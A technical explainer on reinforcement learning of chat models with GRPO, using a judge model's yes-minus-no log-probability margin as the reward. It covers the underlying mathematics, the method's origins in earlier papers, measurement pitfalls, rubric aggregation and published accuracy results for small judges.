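# Training chat models with GRPO on a judge's yes-minus-no log-probabilities

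## What is being trained, what scores it, and where does the method come from?

Training a chat model on a judge's yes-minus-no log-probabilities is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second language model, the judge, scores the chat model's answers. For each answer, the judge receives the conversation, the answer and a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Is this response helpful?" The judge assigns a probability to every word it could produce next, including "Yes" and "No". The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "No". An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then adjusts the chat model to produce answers with higher rewards.

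The method is appealing largely because a developer can write the question in plain English, change it in an afternoon, and train without paying anyone to rate answers. The obvious worry is that the reward measures only how strongly one model leans towards "Yes". Few published experiments use exactly this reward. Most of the evidence comes from close variants, such as the probability of "Yes" alone or a rating from one to five, and results from one variant may not apply to another.

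### The parts

Chat models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and a final matrix converts that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes language models in these two pieces, and the split helps later in comparing judges with older reward models. The scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z$ and dividing by the total:

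$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token. It is zero when the token is certain and falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. A token with a 50% probability has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with a 1% probability has a log-probability of about −4.6. Logarithms are convenient because a model builds its answer token by token, so the probability of the whole answer is a long product, which the logarithm turns into a sum.

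Software produces an answer by drawing a token at random from the distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Reinforcement learning depends on this variety, since it can only favour one answer over another if sampling has produced both.

The policy is the chat model being trained, a response is one answer sampled from it, and the reward is a single number attached to that response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict particular next tokens in example text. Reinforcement learning works on whole responses and supplies negative feedback as well as positive. The book's web edition splits a policy update into two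 factors, the direction to move the model's weights to make an output more likely and a number for how good that output was. The update multiplies the two, so good outputs become more probable and outputs with a negative number become less probable.

One more part holds the policy back. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and unchecked updates would drag the model wherever the score happened to rise. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training, the starting model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity is the average, over the policy's own responses, of their log-probability under the policy minus their log-probability under the starting model. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as the policy turns to text that the starting model would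 rarely produce. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write out the usual objective for a general reward. With the judge's yes-minus-no score $s$ in its place, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the price of drifting. Some teams set that price to zero. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO runs against language-model judges without any KL penalty, because adding one had not improved performance.

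### Once around the loop

In an example from Lambert's book, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The policy samples four responses to this message. The judge receives each response separately, along with the message and the question "Does this response help the user with the problem they raised?" The first two responses below are based on a pair in the book. The other two and all the probabilities are invented, and for simplicity the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1.

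| Response | P(Yes) | P(No) | log P(Yes) − log P(No) | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.58 |
| Acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run and one or two main points | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | +1.96 |
| Recounts the history of public speaking | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | −2.38 |
| Gives a rehearsal timetable with no word of sympathy | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.99 | +1.00 |

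The fourth column is the reward, called the margin from here on. It is positive when the judge gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", negative when "No" is higher, and further from zero the more lopsided the split. The four responses form a group, and GRPO compares each margin with the group's mean, here 0.99. The update makes the sympathetic answer and the timetable more likely and the other two less likely.

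The judge gave "Yes" a 60% probability for the blunt answer in the first row, but training still makes that answer less likely because the other answers in its group scored higher on average. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) derives this behaviour from the algorithm's objective, which lowers the probability of any response that scores below its group's mean. Nobody writes a reference answer or marks which sentence earned the score, and the judge's weights stay fixed throughout. The software then repeats the procedure on the next prompts, typically for hundreds or thousands of updates.

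*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the same training loop as the method described here, but with a different reward: a rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The 30,823 prompts came from two public collections of chat data. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with eight responses per prompt and 128 responses per batch. Training did not use the human preference labels that came with the chat data.

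*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses a score closer to the yes-minus-no score. Its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assessed four responses per question, and the software read the log-probabilities of two labels, 1 and 0, from the judge's first output token. The labels answered whether the judge itself had written the response, and the reward was the log-probability of label 1. This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out reasoning, maths, programming and database questions by between 5.4 and 13.0 percentage points, although the reward did not use correct answers. These tasks all had checkable answers, which everyday chat mostly lacks.

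### What the judge replaces

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT, a purpose-built reward model provides the score. As Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. To give a preference, a person usually picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

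The reward model is itself a modified language model. As Mahan and colleagues explain, developers take the instruction-following model and add a linear predictor that turns the final hidden representation into one number, $r(x,y)$. They fit it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

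Only differences between rewards enter this formula. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction.

A generative judge gives its score through ordinary words, without the separate score output of a reward model. Its margin, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", equals the difference between the two logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden representation, so the margin is also a weighted sum of it, as a reward model's score is. A reward model learns the weights from human comparisons, while a judge uses the weights that already distinguish the word "Yes" from the word "No". The prompt therefore has to steer the judge's hidden representation so that this distinction tracks quality.

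The scales are also related. Mahan and colleagues rearrange the Bradley–Terry formula to show that the reward of a response, minus the reward of a reference response, equals $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that the response beats the reference. This is the log-odds of winning a comparison between two responses, while the margin is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" on a question about one response. A margin of 2 and a reward difference of 2 therefore represent the same odds, but for different events.

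The main practical difference between a reward model and a judge is where the standard of quality comes from. A reward model learns it from annotators' comparisons, including the annotators' assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that referred the user to a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake often means relabelling data or collecting more. With a judge, the developer can rewrite the question, although the judge may not apply the new wording as intended.

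Reward models also go out of date during training, because they learn from responses written by an early version of the policy, which then changes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls such a reward model "stale" and proposes scoring responses directly with an off-the-shelf language model instead. Direct scoring addresses only this source of error, and the policy can still learn to exploit the judge, a problem known as over-optimisation.

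A judge can still depend on human data. Developers can use an existing model with only a prompt, or they can fine-tune it on examples with known verdicts. Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human comparisons, training it to output the token for the response that people had preferred. A generative judge differs from a scalar reward model in the form of its output, though both may be trained on the same data. A statistical survey that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats AI feedback as replacing a human's probability of preferring a response with a machine's. The results then depend on how well the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects the policy.

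### Where the method comes from

The method has no recognised founding paper. It is a combination of parts that researchers built between 2022 and 2024, mostly for other purposes.

Reading a verdict from token probabilities began as a way to study what models know. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it its own answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. They used the probability of the first option, P(True), to measure the model's confidence, but did not train on it. When their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities tended to be close to 50% and did not match the actual success rate well.

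In the same year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) used such probabilities to train a chat assistant. A language model was given two responses and a written principle, and chose the letter of the less harmful response. The researchers normalised the probabilities of the two letters and used them as labels for 182,831 comparisons. When the model chose without reasoning first, these soft labels led to much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1, an early sign that a judge's confidence is worth keeping. The probabilities affected the assistant only indirectly, through a preference model trained on them.

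Lee and colleagues removed that intermediate model. In their direct variant, a language model rated each response from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities and rescaled to between −1 and 1. In their dialogue experiment, the judge was the same checkpoint that the policy started from, so it was no larger than the policy.

In 2024, Mu and colleagues replaced the broad rating with narrow yes-or-no questions. They broke a safety policy into statements such as "Response contains a short apology" and instructed a grader model to output only yes or no. The probabilities of the yes and no tokens went into a weighted sum of about twenty features, which the researchers added to an ordinary reward model's score. They trained the chat model on this total with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time.

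Two more parts of the method came from work on mathematics that year. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" to choose the best of several candidate solutions, without reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. PPO needs a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. GRPO therefore suits a judge that can score many responses with little compute.

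Soon afterwards, methods began subtracting the probability of "no" from that of "yes", at first with plain probabilities rather than log-probabilities. To train a reward model, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) had Llama 3 70B rate how well responses followed particular rules. When asked for numerical scores, Llama almost always gave 0, 0.5 or 1, which was too coarse to tell the rules apart, so the paper used P(Yes) − P(No) as the rating instead.

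The most similar methods date from 2026. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, divided the margin by a temperature, mapped the result to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and set low values to zero. They trained models on maths problems with both PPO and GRPO. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined the score for a single criterion as log P(Yes) − log P(No), but for their GRPO run they took the reward from a small classifier attached to the judge's hidden representation. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* tested the difference between the two logits as a GRPO reward in a small pilot on maths and code.

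## How is the judge's yes or no turned into a score, and how accurate is it?

The software computes the margin from a single next-token prediction, using only the two numbers that the judge's final layer assigns to "Yes" and "No", so the judge doesn't need to write anything. Errors usually come from a prompt or an interface that makes those numbers mean something other than what the developer intended. With small judges, the yes-no scores can also miss distinctions that the judge's hidden representations contain.

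### From the question to the margin

Xie and colleagues used a typical prompt in their study of small judges. They told the judge to act as an impartial grader and gave it the user's instruction, the candidate response and one criterion. They then asked whether the response satisfies the criterion and requested a single word. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the judge's prediction for the next token is a prediction of the verdict.

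The software runs the judge over this text in a single forward pass, which yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary. It then subtracts the "No" logit, $z_{\text{No}}$, from the "Yes" logit, $z_{\text{Yes}}$, to get the margin. By contrast, a judge that writes text needs a forward pass for each token it writes, and a program must then find the verdict in the text.

This gives the difference between the log-probabilities because both contain the same normalising term. From the softmax formula,

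$$\log P(\text{Yes}) = z_{\text{Yes}} - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u), \qquad \log P(\text{No}) = z_{\text{No}} - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u).$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is identical in the two expressions, so it cancels:

$$s = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}.$$

The margin also fixes the yes-probability $p$, which is the share of "Yes" once every other token is set aside. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $P(\text{Yes})$ gives

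$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The margin is therefore the log-odds of $p$.

Suppose the judge's logits are 18.2 for "Yes" and 16.0 for "No", and all other tokens together have 4.3% of the probability. The softmax then gives "Yes" 86.1% and "No" 9.5%. The log-probabilities are −0.15 and −2.35, and their difference is 2.2, the same as 18.2 − 16.0. The yes-probability is 0.861 / (0.861 + 0.095), or about 0.90. If the other tokens had half of the probability, both log-probabilities would fall by the same amount and the difference would still be 2.2.

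Adding 0.69 to the margin doubles the odds of "Yes". A margin of 0 means even odds, 2.2 means about 9 to 1, and 6.9 means about 1,000 to 1. The scale has no upper or lower limit.

### Where the reading goes wrong

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has separate entries for "Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes" with a space in front. Many models favour the version with the space after "Answer:" and the one without it at the start of a chat reply. Suppose a judge gives the spaced "Yes" and "No" probabilities of 70% and 20%, and the unspaced ones 5% and 0.05%. The spaced pair gives a margin of 1.25 and the unspaced pair gives 4.6. Software that reads the wrong pair still gets a plausible number for every response, so the mistake is hard to notice from the scores. The usual fix is to add the probabilities of all the variants of each word before taking logarithms, which gives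 a margin of 1.32 here. The normalising term still cancels.

The judge may also put most of its probability on words other than "Yes" and "No". A model that tends to open with "The" or "Based on" might give "Yes" 0.2% and "No" 0.02%. The margin is then 2.3, the same as for a judge that gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 9%, even though the first judge would almost never begin with either word. Developers can detect this by recording the sum of the two probabilities alongside the margin, and can often fix it with a stricter prompt. For example, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* includes a prompt that requires exactly one character, 0 or 1, with no words, prefix, whitespace, punctuation or explanation.

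A developer who runs the judge on their own machines can see every logit, but commercial interfaces often return only the few most probable tokens. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used an interface that returned the top five log-probabilities for one output token. If "No" is missing from such a list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 99.9% and the fifth token 0.001%, the margin is at least 11.5, but its exact value is unknown. The software needs a fixed rule for these cases, such as using the fifth token's probability for "No". Two responses with different true margins may then receive nearly the same score.

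The same experiment clipped the normalised probability of the positive label to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before taking the logarithm, which prevents one extreme value from producing an infinite or enormous reward. These limits would keep the yes-minus-no margin between −13.8 and 13.8, and responses past a given limit would all score equally.

Rounding can cause similar problems. If software converts the logits to probabilities first, the probability of a very confident "Yes" may round to exactly 1, so that the software has to take the logarithm of zero for "No". Subtracting the logits directly avoids this. But many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can only represent values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If the software stores its logits in that format, small differences between the scores of good responses can disappear.

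The margin also depends on how the model is served. Some systems divide the logits by the sampling temperature before reporting log-probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 would double every margin. Companies that host the same model may run it at different precision or format the prompt differently. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* sent every judge call to one hosting company, turned off the model's reasoning, and rejected any reply that came from another host.

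Verdicts longer than one token are harder to score. A tokeniser may split "Incorrect" into "In" and "correct", and the probability of "In" also covers openings such as "In general". To score the whole verdict, the software appends it to the prompt, runs the judge and adds up the log-probabilities of the verdict's tokens, then does the same for the alternative. Each extra token tends to lower the total, which biases the comparison against longer verdicts. Single-token labels avoid the extra runs but can still be ambiguous. "No" might begin "No, it misses the point" or "No problems found", and "Yes" might begin "Yes, but only partly". Asking the judge for only one word makes these continuations less likely.

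### The difference between plain probabilities

The margin, a difference in log-probabilities, is easy to confuse with the difference in probabilities, $P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$, which is the score in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*. Many of the 100 safety rules in that study were irrelevant to a given conversation, such as a rule about animal welfare in a conversation about cybercrime. When the judge had to choose between "Yes" and "No" in these cases, its probabilities fluctuated. The researchers added a third answer, "Irrelevant", which received most of the probability when a rule did not apply.

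With two answers, $P(\text{Yes})$ determines $P(\text{No})$, so one number is enough. With three, the researchers had to take both into account and chose the difference. It is close to zero for an irrelevant rule, as they intended. The margin behaves differently, as these invented cases show:

| Case | P(Yes) | P(No) | P(Irrelevant) | P(Yes) − P(No) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies and the response follows it | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 2.42 |
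| The rule applies and the judge is torn | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| The rule hardly applies | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.10 |

In the last row, the margin indicates moderate approval because "Yes" is three times as likely as "No", even though both probabilities are tiny. A developer who offers a third answer and still wants to use the margin must handle such cases separately, for instance by leaving out any criterion for which the judge gives "Irrelevant" a high probability.

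When "Yes" and "No" take all the probability, the plain difference equals $2p - 1$ and always ranks responses in the same order as the margin, but the gaps between scores differ. An increase in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.018 to the plain difference and 2.3 to the margin. This study does not show which spacing trains a chat model better, because it used the scores to label pairs of responses for a reward model and never as a GRPO reward.

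### Judges that reason first

In the procedure so far, the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first. A reasoning judge writes an analysis, and the software then reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Zhang and colleagues give an example from a set of grade-school maths problems. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. A proposed solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A conventional reward model, trained to classify solutions, scored it 0.999. A judge trained to check solutions step by step found the error and gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.0015.

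The analysis changes what the final probability measures, because it has usually stated the conclusion already and the verdict token only repeats it. The judge therefore often gives yes or no a probability near 1, even where it could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The uncertainty is now in which analysis the judge writes, so sampling a second analysis of the same response may move the score from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

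Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled several analyses and averaged their yes-probabilities. With $v_1, \dots, v_K$ for the analyses, the score is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i).$$

They normally averaged the score over 32 analyses. In one example from a harder set of maths problems, an analysis correctly identified an algebra mistake and ended in "No", but the average score was 0.438. This is almost exactly 14/32, the average you would get if 14 analyses ended in a near-certain "Yes" and 18 in a near-certain "No". A single analysis would have given a score near 0 or 1, even though the judge's answers were almost evenly split.

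A developer who wants one margin from several analyses should average the probabilities before taking the log-odds. Suppose three analyses give yes-probabilities of 0.999999, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4, which corresponds to a margin of −0.41. Averaging the three separate margins (13.8, −2.2 and −2.2) instead gives 3.1, so one overconfident analysis makes a doubtful response look good.

Reasoning also takes far more compute, because the judge must write perhaps hundreds of tokens for each analysis, whereas the direct reading needs one forward pass. Training requires this extra compute for every response in every group.

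### When the log-probabilities are hidden

Many commercial models return only text. The software can still estimate the yes-probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* did this with GPT-5 Mini, which gave ten verdicts on whether it had written a response itself. If $m$ of $K$ verdicts were positive, the reward was

$$\log \frac{m+1}{K+2}.$$

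This is an estimate of $\log p$, and not of the margin. The added 1 and 2 prevent a logarithm of zero when every verdict is negative. They have the same effect as adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative verdict to the count. The corresponding estimate of the margin would be

$$\log \frac{m+1}{K-m+1}.$$

With ten verdicts, the estimated margin can take only 11 values, from −2.4 to 2.4. Responses with true yes-probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 will usually both get ten yes verdicts and therefore the same score, although their true margins differ by 4.6.

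Chance also affects the ranking of responses. If two responses have true yes-probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, ten verdicts on each will rank them correctly only 62% of the time, tie them 21% of the time, and reverse them 16% of the time. More verdicts reduce this noise, but the compute required rises in proportion.

Even so, the estimate was informative enough for training. In single runs, the policy's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points on commonsense questions, 6.9 on programming and 15.6 on database queries, but fell by 22.7 on grade-school maths. GPT-5 Mini had attributed 85% of the maths answers to itself from the start, leaving little room for improvement, and the policy gradually began writing numbers in a format that the accuracy test did not accept.

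### Several criteria or several judges

A broad question such as "Is this response good?" leaves the judge to decide what matters. Many developers instead write a rubric, a list of narrow criteria with a weight for each, and ask about each criterion separately. Xie and colleagues convert each margin $s_j$ into a yes-probability $p_j$ and take the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j |w_j| \, p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

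The score uses absolute values because some rubrics give mistakes negative weights. The researchers reworded these criteria so that "Yes" always meant the response had avoided the mistake, so every weight could count as positive. In one of their examples, an answer about collisions between gas molecules met six of seven criteria and failed the other by using the wrong kind of average speed. Its score from GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.773, so the failed criterion carried almost a quarter of the total weight.

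*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* uses a plain average of five rule scores. A small model selects the five rules for each pair of responses, favouring relevant rules on which the two responses differ most.

Averaging margins instead of probabilities can reverse a ranking. For example, if one response has yes-probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 on three equally weighted criteria and another has 0.70 on all three, the second has the higher average probability (0.70 against 0.67), but the first has the higher average margin (1.23 against 0.85). The judge's high confidence on two criteria outweighs the first response's clear failure on the third. The average margin is therefore risky for a rubric with a criterion that must not fail, such as a safety rule. Summing $\log p_j$ penalises failures much more heavily and gives −2.4 for the first response and −1.1 for the second.

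Averaging the margins of several judges can give one judge much more influence than the others. One model's margins may range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1 on the same responses, so a plain average would depend almost entirely on the first model. Developers can instead average the yes-probabilities, which all lie between 0 and 1, or rescale each judge's margins to the same spread before averaging.

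### Training a judge on the two tokens

A judge can work from a prompt alone, but training it on examples with known verdicts usually makes it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and appended their yes-or-no question about correctness to each. They then fine-tuned the model to answer "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one.

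The loss for a correct solution is $-\log P(\text{Yes})$. When "Yes" and "No" together have all the probability, this equals $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the margin, $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. For an incorrect solution, the sign of $s$ flips. Training on the two tokens is therefore logistic regression on the margin, and it raises the margin for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones.

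If only 20% of the solutions in actual use are correct, a judge trained on an equal mixture of correct and incorrect solutions will overstate the log-odds of correctness by about 1.4. The error is the same for every solution, so it changes verdicts near the threshold but not which solution scores higher.

Two additions used the model's ability to write. The researchers mixed in correct solutions as text to imitate, so that the same model learned both to solve problems and to check them. They also trained a version that wrote an analysis before its verdict. For the maths problems, another model wrote the example analyses after being shown a reference solution. Selecting analyses by verdict alone was not enough, because a worthless analysis has a 50% chance of ending in the right verdict. The researchers left the reference out when they trained the judge.

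Using Gemma 2 9B as the reasoning judge to choose among several candidate solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On a harder competition set, a judge trained only on grade-school problems raised it from 28% to 44.6%. These 2024 results are for choosing among finished answers, which is less demanding of a judge than reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

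*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives a theory of how such training generalises to new responses. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed and training changes only the judge's final matrix. Under that assumption, one training step on a good and a bad response changes the probability of "Yes" for a third response. The change depends mainly on how similar the third response's hidden representation is to those of the other two, and hardly at all on whether the responses share particular words.

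The same calculation is simpler for the margin. Let $h$ be the representation of the new response at the point of the verdict, $h^+$ and $h^-$ those of the good and bad training responses, and $\eta$ the step size. The change in the new response's margin is

$$\Delta s = \eta \left( a \, \langle h, h^+ \rangle - b \, \langle h, h^- \rangle \right),$$

where the angle brackets are inner products, which measure how far two representations point in the same direction. The factor $a$ is $1 - P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})$ for the good response, and $b$ is $1 - P(\text{No}) + P(\text{Yes})$ for the bad one. Both lie between 0 and 2 and approach zero once the judge answers correctly with confidence. A new response gains if its representation resembles that of the good example and loses if it resembles that of the bad one.

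Another kind of reward model, the implicit reward model, scores a response by the probability of its words compared with their probability under a reference model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* trained small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly, but ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly when the answers were paraphrased. Conventional reward models, which score the hidden representation, got all the paraphrased pairs right. The paper reports that its main conclusions about conventional reward models also hold for judges that answer with a "Yes" token.

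This robustness depends on the quality of the judge's representations. If a judge represents a fluent wrong answer much like a correct one, the formula predicts that the wrong answer will gain from the training too. Conventional reward models also lost some accuracy in a more realistic test, in which the researchers paraphrased or translated general chat responses.

### How accurate the readings are

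Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison in August 2026. They used Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and obtained a verdict on each rubric criterion in three ways. First, they had the model write its verdict as a 1 or a 0. Second, they computed the margin and counted anything above zero as "Yes". Third, they trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict the verdict from the model's hidden representation at the end of the prompt, without changing the language model itself.

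In this comparison, GPT-4o's verdicts served as the correct answers. To check them, a member of the research team labelled 600 decisions from the general-purpose test set without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels agreed 90.9% of the time after weighting. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, which matter most in everyday chat.

The general-purpose set had six criteria per question and used weighted accuracy. The science set had six to eleven criteria per question and used macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's "Yes" verdicts that are right with the share of true "Yes" cases the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent for "No", so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

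| Judge | General: written verdict | General: margin | General: probe | Science: written verdict | Science: margin | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

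The margin beat the written verdict at every size on both sets. Part of this advantage may come from the format, because the two methods used different prompts and a written verdict counted as invalid if the software could not parse it, which cannot happen with a margin.

The probe was more accurate than the margin in every comparison, by a wide gap for small models on science questions and by less than a percentage point for the 8B model on the general set. Like the margin, the probe is a weighted sum of a hidden representation, but it learns its weights from GPT-4o's labels and can use an earlier layer. The 1.7B model's representations therefore contained much of the information needed to judge the science answers, but its yes-no scores did not reflect it well.

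The test probably exaggerates the margin's weakness as a reward. The researchers tuned the probe's threshold on separate data but fixed the margin's threshold at zero. If a judge leans towards "Yes", all its margins can be too high by a similar amount, and a threshold of zero then gives many wrong verdicts even if better responses score higher. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a constant lean would cancel out. The 1.7B model did lean towards "Yes" in its written verdicts, wrongly approving 33.7% of all criterion decisions and wrongly rejecting 4.2%. For example, it accepted an answer that named nuclear fusion as the process that releases energy in stars but omitted a required explanation. Macro-F1 cannot show how much of the margin's error came from a constant lean.

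*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger judge, as a baseline. The judge was asked whether each response fully and correctly solved the task, and its score came from the probabilities of the labels 1 and 0. When one correct and one incorrect response are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score 80% of the time on commonsense questions and programming, 87% on database queries and 89% on maths. These percentages depend only on the order of the scores, so they would be the same for the margin. However, the pairs could come from different questions, while GRPO needs the right order among responses to the same question.

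Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to write out the verdicts for a whole rubric at once. On the general set, this raised the 1.7B model's accuracy with written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902 but lowered its accuracy with the margin from 0.766 to 0.713. The drop probably occurred because the margin came from a prompt about a single criterion, which did not match the training format. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training on the same question and tokens that they later used for scoring.

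A probe needs labels, but 50 labelled questions were enough for the 1.7B probe to reach a macro-F1 of 0.767 on the science set, and 1,000 raised it to 0.834. Its score fell to 0.741 on a harder set that included answers from two other model families, where the yes-minus-no margin scored 0.424. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical ones.

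Xie and colleagues did not test the margin in their GRPO runs, which trained Qwen3 4B Base on four responses to each science question. With the 1.7B probe's probabilities as the reward, the model's average rubric score on 100 held-out questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643 (95% confidence interval 0.573 to 0.708). With written verdicts from the 8B model, it rose to 0.594 (0.523 to 0.662). The intervals overlap widely, so the probe's lead may be chance. The saving in computation is clearer, since judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 with the 8B model.

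GPT-4o graded the final policies and had also labelled the probe's training data, so its grades may have favoured the probe. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the trained policy's answer in 72 of 100 cases and the starting model's in 6, with the rest tied or unclear. This gives some independent support for the gain over the starting model, but there was no such comparison with the policy trained on written verdicts.

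The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on the fixed test set, with a macro-F1 of 0.864, but the policy trained with it was the worst, scoring 0.506. In a sample of eight groups from late in training, the probe gave every response a reward above 0.95, and the rewards within a group had an average standard deviation of 0.0005, so it barely distinguished between the four answers that GRPO had to compare. The 1.7B probe's rewards varied about 60 times as much.

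## How does GRPO use the scores to change the chat model?

GRPO makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's mean and less likely if it scores below. The further the score is from the mean, the stronger the push. The standard version also rescales the scores in every group to the same spread, so a small difference between scores can affect the model as much as a large one.

### The steps

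For each prompt $x$, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The software samples $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, from the policy and records the probability of each token it draws.
2. The judge scores each response separately, which gives the margins $s_1, \dots, s_G$.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean margin, $\bar{s}$, from each margin.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_s$, to get the advantages:

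$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

5. It gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage, $A_i$.
6. It adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It then discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated policy.

Suppose the judge gives four responses yes-probabilities of 0.999, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6. Their mean margin is 3.53 and the standard deviation is 2.45.

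| Yes-probability | Margin | Margin minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.38 | 1.38 | Much more likely |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.07 | 0.44 | Slightly more likely |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −1.33 | −0.54 | Slightly less likely |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −3.12 | −1.27 | Much less likely |

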